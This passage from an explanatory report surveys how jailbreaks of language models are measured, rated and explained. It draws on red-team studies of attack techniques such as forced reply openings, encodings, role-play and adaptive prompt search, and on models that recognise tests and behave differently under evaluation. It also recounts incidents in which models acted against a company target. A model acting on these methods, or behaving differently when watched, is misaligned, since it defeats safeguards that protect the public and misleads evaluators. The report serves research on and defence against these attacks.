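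The baseline changes as other tools improve. In July 2026, in an earlier draft of a similar scale, Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbroken model that discovered the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have helped attackers a great deal. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same output would score zero. A rating therefore needs a date. It also depends on other companies' models, because a jailbreak is rated less severe if a rival's unprotected model can already do the same thing. This is a sensible way to measure added risk, but it means one company's weak safeguards can lower the ratings of jailbreaks in other companies' models.

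Scope distinguishes a narrow jailbreak from one that could help an attacker both find software flaws and write malware. Ease of deployment measures the skill needed to handle the model, not hacking skill. Anthropic's draft makes the same distinction, and a jailbreak can require a lot of one kind of skill and very little of the other. Under the draft, the capability score is also lower when the model produces many candidate answers and only an expert could pick out those that work.

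Discoverability is the least stable of the four scores. Under Anthropic's draft, a technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the full score if it is public. A jailbreak's severity rating can therefore rise when the technique is made public, even if the model hasn't changed.

Anthropic's draft adds its four scores to produce a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it. Any such sum assumes that a point for discovery is worth as much as a point for scope, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. The Forum's emphasis on capability gain only partly solves this problem.

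The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then. One way to test it would be to have separate teams rate the same jailbreaks. If one team rates a jailbreak "low" and another rates it "critical", developers and outsiders will keep arguing about severity even though they use the same terms.

### When a model recognises the test

All these measures assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. If it recognises a share r of the test items and behaves differently on them, the measured rate is a mixture:

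measured rate = r·h₁ + (1 − r)·h₂

Here h₁ is the rate of harmful replies when the model recognises a test, and h₂ is the rate when it does not. Suppose a model gives no harmful replies to items it recognises but gives them to 5 per cent of the rest. If it recognises 90 per cent of the items, the measured rate is 0.5 per cent, a tenth of what users might experience. Adding more items of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

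A model can recognise a test because it saw the questions in training. Anthropic's November paper recommends new and varied test data to address this. A model can also recognise a test from its setting, such as an office with three employees and an unguarded file called "passwords". New questions do not help in that case, and testers need more realistic environments.

Recognising a test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but Claude Opus 4.7 carried on. The research model's behaviour in a simulation could therefore overstate what it would knowingly do to a real company. Testers have to measure the error for each model rather than assume its direction.

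Testers can run the same tasks in an obviously artificial setting and in a realistic one and compare the rates. If the realistic version still contains signs that it is a test, the comparison will probably understate the effect of recognising a test. Testers can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 for evaluation awareness, among other properties, in February 2026.

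Where testers can tell which items the model recognised as tests, they can calculate a separate rate for the others, but from a smaller sample. If a model resists all of 1,500 random attacks but recognises 90 per cent of them as tests, only 150 show how it behaves when it treats a request as real, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.2 to 2 per cent.

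## What tests of current models have found

Published tests of the same model can seem to contradict each other. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI reported that 1,500 attacks on Claude Fable 5 had produced no universal jailbreak. But Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports 620 harmful replies from the same model under automated attacks. The two studies used different attacks, and the first result concerns universal jailbreaks while the second counts individual harmful replies. Two other sources help explain the gap: a Cisco study that compares single messages with conversations, and UK AISI's figures on how long experts need to get past a model's safeguards.

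### Known attacks in new combinations

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI tested whether frontier models withstand attacks that almost anyone could find. It collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The team adapted most of these techniques because developers tend to block the exact wording of well-known attacks.

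Twenty-three of the techniques present the harmful request, for example inside a story. Another 21 add something to the request, such as a false claim of authority. Seventeen change the form of the text or turn it into an image, and six are fixed follow-up messages. An attack on the library's chatbot might combine a story about a gardener, a claim to be the head librarian, a translation into Latin and a follow-up that asks for more detail. The techniques form more than 100 million valid combinations. A program picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

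The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. Half are technical requests that would be harmful regardless of the user's reason, and the rest state a harmful aim more openly. Trying every attack on every request for four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so the team screened attacks in three rounds. An attack reached the second round if it succeeded on at least four of eight requests in a domain, and the third if it succeeded on half of another 24. It counted as a universal jailbreak if it then met FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold on all 72 requests in the domain.

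| Model | Random attacks that became universal jailbreaks | Expert-guided attacks that did | Total | Average cost per jailbreak in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200, if one exists |

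Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also yielded none.

Many of these 448 attacks share the same few techniques, so they do not represent 448 separate weaknesses in Grok 4.5. The expert's success rate is more informative than the number of attacks. Seventy-seven per cent of the expert's combinations unlocked at least one domain, so someone with similar experience would usually succeed on the first try. Expert and random attacks did best in largely the same domains, which suggests that the expert exploited the same weak points more efficiently rather than finding new ones.

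Grok 4.5 improved on its predecessor, Grok 4.3, only in biology, where the expert's attacks had produced ten jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 but produced none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more. The cost estimates also list no biological jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The biology results are less certain than the others because the automatic judges missed a larger share of the harmful replies. A reply counted as harmful only if three judges, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, agreed. When members of the team labelled 600 replies by hand, they found that the judges had wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the harmless replies and missed 23.6 per cent of the harmful ones. In biology, they missed a third. If the judges missed a third of every attack's successes, even an attack that always worked would score only 67 per cent, which is below the threshold.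 The misses can't be spread that evenly, since the same judges found ten biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, but some other jailbreaks could have gone uncounted.

The hand-labelled sample also contained no successful attacks on Claude or GPT models, so it is unknown how often the judges missed successful attacks on them. However, FAR.AI first tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting, which should have made them somewhat easier to break.

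### What the costs mean

The $58 and $278 figures are FAR.AI's spending on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak but must confirm that it works reliably, so Timm and colleagues made a second estimate that includes about a hundred test requests to confirm each promising attack and allows for near-duplicates. By this method, a jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of a Grok 4.5 jailbreak in the cyberattack domain at $24 by the first method and $206 by the second. Both methods rank the models in the same order.

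All these figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound for this kind of search, based on the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. It reflects the size of the search, and Grok 4.5 has the same bound in biology.

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security", because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. His point is fair, since FAR.AI checked whether replies were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct or would help a real attacker. But differences in severity do not explain why two competitors' models withstood the same attacks.

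FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if its developer has deployed reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of these attacks reliably gets practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that some developers already use, and suggests governments could require it when buying AI systems.

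Passing the standard is weak evidence that a model is secure, although failing it is a clear warning. The standard covers only two kinds of misuse and leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. A developer could also train a model to resist these 67 techniques without making it much harder to break in other ways. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change.

Some models outside this comparison did even worse. In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (2026) reported that attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every domain. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked without changes. In November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3 per cent of harmful requests when asked directly but up to 99.4 per cent under attack,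 so a test made up only of direct requests would have missed the weakness.

### Single messages and conversations

FAR.AI wrote all its messages in advance, including the follow-ups, whereas a person who gets a refusal can adapt the next message to it. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) tested 15 closed models, each with 2,006 single prompts and an average of 466 multi-turn attacks. The multi-turn strategies included role-play, gradual escalation and rewording a request after a refusal.

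The table lists the eight models whose rates changed by more than 15 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest single-turn rate.

| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +22 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19 |
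| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | +19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | −34 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −35 |

Nova 2 Lite ranked twelfth out of 15 on single prompts and first on multi-turn attacks. A company choosing between Nova 2 Lite and GPT-5.4 would reach opposite conclusions from the two tests. The study counts Grok 4.1 Fast as two models because turning on its reasoning mode halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks. A success rate reported for Grok 4.1 Fast therefore means little without the reasoning setting.

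Differences among the safest models are much less certain. Eight models had multi-turn rates between 7.9 and 16.2 per cent. With 466 attacks, a rate of 11 per cent has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because conversations contained nearly five attacks on average, and attacks in the same conversation are not independent.

Attack success rates varied more between models than between strategies. Averaged over all the models, they ranged from 20.0 per cent for gradual escalation to 29.9 per cent for role-play. Within each strategy, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points.

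Conley and Chang say that their comparison is not causal, so the change column does not isolate the effect of a longer conversation. The two tests may also have differed in what they asked for. Cisco deliberately included single prompts that had worked well before, and the most successful ones sought hate speech, profanity or specialised advice. Many of these outputs are far less dangerous than help with a chemical weapon, so the rates aren't comparable with FAR.AI's.

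The study used existing labels for success without rechecking them, and gives no error rate for the judges. It tested models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product. Cisco sells AI security, so it stands to gain when customers worry about the models they use. Its advice that buyers commission independent multi-turn tests if a vendor can't supply results serves that business interest, but is still sensible because the single-turn results predicted the multi-turn ones so badly.

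### Attacks that adapt to refusals

Franco, who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used his laboratory's open-source tool, HackAgent, to compare TAP and PAIR, which adapt to the model's replies, with two methods that do not. PAP sends a single message that presents the request persuasively, for example by appealing to authority, and the other method disguises the request in fixed ways, such as by encoding it.

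Franco first tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later added Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. Each percentage is the share of attempts that his panel of five judge models confirmed.

| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (searches a tree of prompts) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR (rewrites one prompt repeatedly) | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not tested |
| PAP (sends one persuasive message) | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
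| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The PAIR tests used a different subset of the list of harmful goals for each model, so the two PAIR figures are not directly comparable.

Fixed disguises almost never worked. This agrees with the result from FAR.AI, which also used fixed attacks and found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. Methods that could react to a refusal worked far more often. The exception was Fable 5.1, on which a single persuasive message worked almost as often as a full tree search.

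With TAP and PAP combined, attacks succeeded 2.7 per cent of the time against Fable 5, 5.8 per cent against Opus 4.8 and 8.2 per cent against Fable 5.1, the newest model. Fable 5 had the lowest rate however many judges had to agree that an attack had succeeded, but Opus 4.8 had a higher rate than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough.

Part of the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 may come from the attacker, because Franco used a newer and possibly better model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1. He argues that a better attacker should have improved all the methods by a similar amount, whereas persuasion improved much more than the others. This is suggestive, but the newer model could be especially good at writing persuasive messages. Franco considers the direction of the change better supported than its size, and says that attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would settle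 the question.

The three models also differed in the kinds of request they were vulnerable to. The next table combines the results for TAP and PAP, which Franco ran in full on all three, with rates calculated from his counts.

| Harm category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, harassment and hate speech | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Privacy and personal data | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
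| Physical harm and dangerous instructions | 4.2% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Fraud and other crime | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Misinformation and political harm | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Sexual, violent or culturally offensive content | 5.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| Copyright and ownership | 2.1% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| Harmful advice and manipulation | 3.8% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |

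Attacks succeeded much more often on some narrower topics. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 45.6 per cent of the time when the goal was psychological manipulation. Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware, at 26.7 per cent, and Fable 5 on misinformation, at 21.7 per cent. A company choosing a model for customer service may therefore care about different results from one choosing a model for programming.

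Combined rates can also hide changes in opposite directions. In child safety, the combined rates for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are almost the same, although the success rate of tree search fell from 10.2 to 5.5 per cent and that of persuasion rose from 0.1 to 4.6 per cent.

In a small sample that Franco read by hand, about a fifth of the confirmed replies began with a refusal or an educational framing but then gave the harmful content. He has not checked a larger sample by hand. He also did not test the filters and account monitoring of a finished product, which would probably lower the rates.

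Franco concludes that even the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". This is true if the attacker would accept any harmful reply, but "reliably" is too strong for an attacker with one particular goal, because even the tree search failed on more than 91 per cent of the goals for each model.

### Experts with hours to spend

UK AISI employs experts who can combine known techniques, adapt to refusals and invent new techniques. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, Davies (2025) reported that they had found jailbreaks for every system they tested, but that the work had become harder. For some models, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

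That is a 42-fold increase, but if few experts took part, the true factor could be much smaller or larger. The improvement is probably real. If each figure came from a single attempt, and success was equally likely at every moment, two equally strong safeguards would produce an increase this large only about 2 per cent of the time.

The effort needed to jailbreak a model also depended on the subject and the type of model. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not consistently safer, because capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvement to investment in safeguards.

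These figures predate Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so they neither confirm nor contradict FAR.AI's results for those models. A Russian-language article, МирТесен's *Британский институт безопасности выявил серьёзные уязвимости в модели OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*, says that UK AISI later found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol that let users find and exploit software flaws. This second-hand account is weak evidence, but such a finding would be compatible with FAR.AI's. Timm and colleagues say that automated searches that adapt to the target can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

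### How one model can pass and fail

The results are easiest to reconcile for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which FAR.AI and Franco both attacked. FAR.AI looked for one fixed template that would get a model to comply with most requests in a domain. Franco's programs could write a new prompt for every goal, and each success counted even if the prompt would have failed on all the other goals. If a template worked on a tenth of the requests, FAR.AI would almost certainly have dropped it in the first round, while Franco would have counted every success.

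The subjects differed too. FAR.AI tested weapons and cyberattacks, the areas where, according to Timm and colleagues, developers have put the most effort into safeguards. Most of Franco's categories were outside these areas. In cybersecurity, where the two tests overlap, TAP and PAP succeeded against Fable 5 in 4 of 1,450 attempts. Fable 5 therefore looks strong there in both tests, and much of the apparent contradiction comes from other subjects. Opus 4.8, however, gave harmful replies in 9.2 per cent of Franco's attempts despite yielding no universal jailbreak in cybersecurity, so an attacker could get help with some requests without a template that works on most of them.

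FAR.AI's results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that someone who copies and combines public techniques will have trouble getting reliable help with weapons or cyberattacks. They are much weaker evidence that a well-funded expert would. At $200 an hour, seven hours of an expert's work costs $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound on the cost of an attack. The seven-hour figure comes from older models, and newer ones may take longer, but the bound does not rule out a cheaper attack by a person. The bound also does not cover agents, and attackers sometimes got GPT-5.6 Sol to follow planted instructions.

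FAR.AI and Cisco both found Grok and Gemini models much easier to break than Claude models. They tested different versions with different attacks, so this shared finding is less likely to result from one team's choice of prompts. The GPT models are harder to rank, since GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's fixed attacks, but the older GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did much worse in Cisco's conversations than on single prompts.

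There is less evidence about newer models. FAR.AI's July paper, Cisco's study and Franco's tests include no attacks on GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon or Claude Opus 5.5. Results for earlier versions are not a reliable guide to newer ones, since persuasion worked far more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5.

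## Why safeguards fail

A model can label a request harmful and still answer it. Timm and colleagues asked the four main models in their comparison to classify the 360 harmful requests without answering them. Three models labelled all 360 harmful and Grok 4.5 labelled 359, though the researchers counted a blocked query as a "harmful" label. Yet Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the requests at least once in ten tries without any attack, and hundreds of attacks also succeeded against it. Misclassification therefore explains few of its failures, although a model may not label the same request harmful when it is disguised.

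Researchers have proposed several other causes, but *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the reasons "insufficiently understood", and there may be no single answer. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) looked for the smallest set of changes inside the model that would restore its refusal after a successful jailbreak. They sought a separate explanation for each jailbreak because different attacks may strengthen or suppress different concepts in the model. They needed six changes on average, whereas earlier methods often failed after 20.

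### Following instructions against refusing

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes that later work still uses. One is competing objectives. A chatbot learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a message that makes these goals conflict. Suppose a child tells the library's chatbot to begin its answer with "Of course, the word is". This instruction is harmless in itself, and training rewards the model for following it. Once those words are in the reply, "marigold" would be a more natural continuation than a refusal.

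If this explanation is right, the content of the instruction should matter. Wei and colleagues tested this with 32 harmful requests based on the developers' red teaming. GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 22 per cent of the requests when told to open with words of agreement, and to 6 per cent when told to open with "Hello!". That difference, seven requests against two, could be due to chance. The result was clearer when they gave the model style rules. Rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal produced harmful replies to 25 per cent of the requests, while the opposite rules produced none.

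On Claude v1.3, the style rules worked for 16 per cent of requests and the agreeable opening worked for none. The theory of competing objectives does not explain why the same conflict makes safeguards fail in one model but not in another.

Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to what developers train the model to do. In simplified form, the reinforcement learning for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, had this goal:

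maximise over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

Here π is the model in training, and r(x, y) is the preference score for its reply y to the message x. KL measures how far π has moved from π₀, the model before this step. The last term rewards π for predicting ordinary text z. The weights β and γ set the balance between the terms. Only the score r can reward a refusal, while the other two terms hold the model close to its earlier behaviour. A larger model trained on the same objective faces the same trade-off. Developers could give refusals more weight, but that would probably increase over-refusal.

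Wei and colleagues could not look inside GPT-4 or Claude, so they call their confirmation indirect. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers switched off attention heads, small components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. They sorted the heads into "safety heads" and "continuation heads" by how switching them off changed the success rate of attacks. This fits the idea of two competing tendencies. However, whatever causes jailbreaks, removing parts of a model will usually make some attacks easier and others harder, so finding two groups is weak evidence by itself.

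### Abilities that safety training did not reach

The other cause Wei and colleagues proposed is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its general abilities from a huge variety of text, but its safety training covers a much narrower range. It may therefore understand requests in forms that it never learned to refuse. If the library's chatbot was trained to keep secrets only when asked in plain English, it might reveal the word to a child who asks in Pig Latin.

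This predicts that only models able to read base64 are vulnerable to requests encoded in it, which is the pattern Microsoft's red team described. Wei and colleagues tested this on three models. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful replies to 3 per cent of the encoded requests, and 91 per cent of its replies were unclear, mostly because it could not follow the encoding. GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 34 per cent and Claude v1.3 to 38 per cent.

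Those attacks also asked for an encoded reply. The success rate against GPT-4 fell to 9 per cent when the researchers encoded only the request and to 6 per cent when they encoded only the reply. They concluded that the words a model has already written influence whether it refuses, so mismatched generalisation may not be the only cause even here.

The theory explains failures afterwards better than it predicts them. Microsoft could not have used it to predict, for example, that the refusals of its Phi-3.5 models would carry over from English to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. To predict which unfamiliar inputs will defeat a safeguard, researchers would need to know how much each input differs from the training examples, and companies rarely publish those examples.

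*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination, because the combination is further from anything in the model's safety training. It treats the results of its compound attacks as confirmation of mismatched generalisation. But a combination can also put more pressure on the model to comply, which would fit competing objectives just as well. The strongest single attack in *Jailbroken* used both principles and succeeded against GPT-4 on 94 per cent of the 32 requests.

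### Refusals that depend on the first words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. The probability of a harmful reply h to a message x is a product:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(h₂, …, hₙ | x, h₁)

Training can make a model much less likely to start a harmful reply without making it less likely to finish one. Suppose a library's chatbot is meant to keep the word "marigold" secret. After training, it opens with "The word is" only once in 10,000 replies, but when it does, it still continues with "marigold" 95 per cent of the time. A tester who asks for the word directly will see almost no leaks, but an attacker who can make the reply start with "The word is" will succeed 95 per cent of the time.

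Ordinary training encourages models to rely on refusing at the start of a reply. People who write example answers rarely write one that starts to help with a harmful request and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies. Once it opens nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what would follow one.

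Qi and colleagues tested how the opening words of a reply affect its safety, using small versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, two open-weight families. Without safety training, the Llama model gave harmful replies to 68.6 per cent of 330 requests. When the researchers started its replies with an apology and a refusal, the rate fell to 2.1 per cent, so a few words were enough to make a model without safety training look safe. The safety-trained version gave no harmful replies when asked directly, but the rate rose to 42 per cent when the researchers started its replies with the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

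They then trained that model on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and turns into a refusal. The table shows how often attacks produced a harmful reply.

| Attack on Llama 2 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer already in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens already in place | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Repeated sampling with different settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
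| GCG suffix, same set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, the set from the original GCG paper | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The extra training reduced general usefulness only slightly. A further experiment supports the same explanation. Retraining the safety-trained model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5 to 88.9 per cent. When the researchers strongly penalised changes to the first five tokens, the rate reached only 4.6 per cent.

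These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect. They don't explain the remaining GCG successes, and small models from 2023 and 2024 may not represent today's frontier models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training as shallow, but cites Qi and colleagues for the claim. Its method has the model assess the request and write a decision before answering, so that safety no longer depends on an opening phrase.

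*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, inserted it partway through a reply, and examined the model's activations there. The further a harmful reply had gone, the more clearly those activations identified it as harmful. The model therefore contained the information needed for a refusal while it continued to answer.

### Long conversations

After twenty friendly messages about flowers and three riddles, the library's rule is a small part of the model's input, and the chatbot has been helpful in all its recent replies. If this gradual change of context weakens refusals, the final request should succeed more often after these messages than on its own.

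The evidence that models' behaviour changes over several turns is suggestive but indirect. In Cisco's study of closed models, most of the models that showed a large difference were more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks than to single prompts, but three from Amazon were less vulnerable. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that in an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, multi-turn success rates were two to ten times the single-turn rates. But an attacker with several messages also has several chances and can learn from each refusal, so the higher rates could come from persistence rather than from any change in the model's behaviour.

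A fairer test would use the same final request in three settings: alone, after a gradual build-up, and after an equally long chat about something else. If the unrelated chat raised the success rate as much as the build-up did, the cause would be length. If only the build-up raised it, the cause would be the earlier requests the model had complied with.

### Filters that see one message at a time

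A filter can miss an attack even when the model's behaviour does not change. If a child asks for the eight letters of the secret word one at a time, an output filter that checks each reply separately will pass them all. Better accuracy on single messages would not help, because a reply containing one letter is harmless on its own.

The library could easily test this explanation by running saved conversations through two versions of the filter, one that reads each message separately and one that reads the whole conversation so far. Timm and colleagues recommend that filters take the conversation history into account, based on their experience of red teaming, but they did not compare the two designs. Giarrusso and colleagues add that many filters look for harmful content, which may appear only at the end of an attack, so these filters detect little in the earlier steps.

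Checking the whole conversation would also fail if a child started a new chat for each letter, or if eight children each asked for one letter. Only monitoring across conversations or accounts could connect those requests, and it might also flag eight children who were playing fairly.

For agents, there is a further cause, the mixing of instructions and data in one stream of text.

### Whether more capable models are safer

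Greater ability seems to help models resist some attacks but expose them to others. *Jailbroken* reports that one popular role-play attack succeeded on 97 per cent of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75 per cent with the more capable GPT-4, while encoding requests in base64 worked only on GPT-4. Davies recalls that some people had expected smarter models to understand attacks well enough to resist them.

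The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how often attacks on them succeeded. It found the weak correlation that Davies cited (R² = 0.097), with more capable models resisting attacks slightly better on average.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition in March and April 2025 in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules. The organisers picked 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but was not correspondingly harder to attack. o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but differed greatly in how well they resisted attacks.

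The correlation is less certain than the number of attempts suggests, because each model contributes only one data point. If the comparison covers all 19 models, the correlation is about 0.31, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.17 to 0.67. The data would then be compatible with no relation, or with one that accounts for 45 per cent of the variation. The competition also tested agents, and instructions planted in documents and other data succeeded far more often than attacks through direct chat (27.1 against 5.7 per cent). The correlation may therefore reflect prompt injection as much as jailbreaks.

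The UK AI Security Institute attributes differences in robustness mostly to the effort that companies put into defences. The best support comes from comparisons within a single model, where capability cannot be the explanation. In one such comparison, the institute's experts needed five hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Investment may not explain the whole gap, because the institute also notes that subjects with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend. The report also does not measure what each company spent. Timm and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, and credit more than a year of work on several layers of defence for the most robust models they tested.

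A more capable model can be easier to attack if its safeguards do not keep up. In the institute's example, an attacker and a model communicate in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model cannot read. Wei and colleagues had warned of this in 2023 and argued that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

### What a reasoning setting shows

About half as many of Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode on as with it off. Because this comparison varies one setting on a single model, it is better evidence that configuration affects safety than a comparison between companies, but it does not show how. Reasoning may give the model time to detect an attack, it may give a monitor something to check, or the developer may have trained the two modes differently.

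Reasoning has helped other models less. In the 2025 competition, it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. Reasoning also gives attackers something new to imitate, and contestants in that competition used fake reasoning successfully more than a year before OpenAI announced GPT-Red.

### Failures that need no attacker

Red-teaming exercises often find problems that have little to do with safeguards. In Rome, for example, the students' overall success rate covered tasks on gender bias, ethnic bias and false statements as well as the hidden-word task.

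The library chatbot's wrong closing time was a false statement too. Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, means telling users what they want to hear. If a child insists that botanists class the tomato as a vegetable, the chatbot might drop its correct answer and agree. Bias might lead it to recommend books about engines to boys and books about ponies to girls. These failures can all happen without an adversary or a forbidden request, so there may be nothing for the model to refuse. UK AISI files its April 2026 post on reducing sycophancy under "Human Influence".

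An attacker can still exploit such weaknesses, for example by pressing a model until it agrees with a false premise. But the right repair depends on the failure. A filter that stops a model from revealing a secret word would not stop it from giving the wrong closing time. Preventing that error requires an accurate source and a check of the answer against it.

### What a patch can remove

Developers can often block a particular attack. Claude v1.3 withstood every role-play attack in *Jailbroken*, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. But it also refused a harmless request in the same format, and at least one other attack worked for each of the 32 harmful requests. The patch had blocked one technique without fixing the underlying weakness. Similarly, when Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks, the mechanisms behind the originals often carried over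 to the adapted versions.

Developers can make broader repairs for some causes, such as letting a filter read the whole conversation, adding a known encoding to the safety training, or teaching a model to recover from a bad opening. Mismatched generalisation is likely to return in new forms, because every new ability gives the model another kind of input on which it may not have learned to refuse. Competing objectives may last as long as the same model must both follow strangers' instructions and refuse some of them. Wei and colleagues suggest that a full solution might require building human values into a model from the start of training.

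They also thought that combinations of simple attacks might be the hardest to defend against. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have since withstood 1,500 such combinations, but this does not show that the conflict inside the models is gone. When Timm and colleagues sent Fable 5 their harmful requests without any attack, Anthropic's system blocked every one before the model could reply. A separate classifier can block requests without facing the same conflict because it is not trained to be helpful.

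## How failures are reported to developers and repaired

The program that attacked the library's chatbot found a message that made it reveal the secret word seven times out of ten. To get the weakness fixed in the model itself, the library has to convince the model's developer that the weakness is real, new and worth repairing.

### From discovery to retest

The tester first reproduces the finding in new conversations. She records the messages, the model version, the settings and the number of failures and successes. A developer who tried the library's message only once would have a 30 per cent chance of seeing a refusal, and might then dismiss the report.

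Anthropic does not pay for security reports that lack the detail needed to reproduce the problem. OpenAI (2026) requires that attacks that hijack a user's agent work at least half the time. This threshold saves staff from investigating one-off results, but it also excludes an attack that works one time in five, which an attacker could still use by trying repeatedly.

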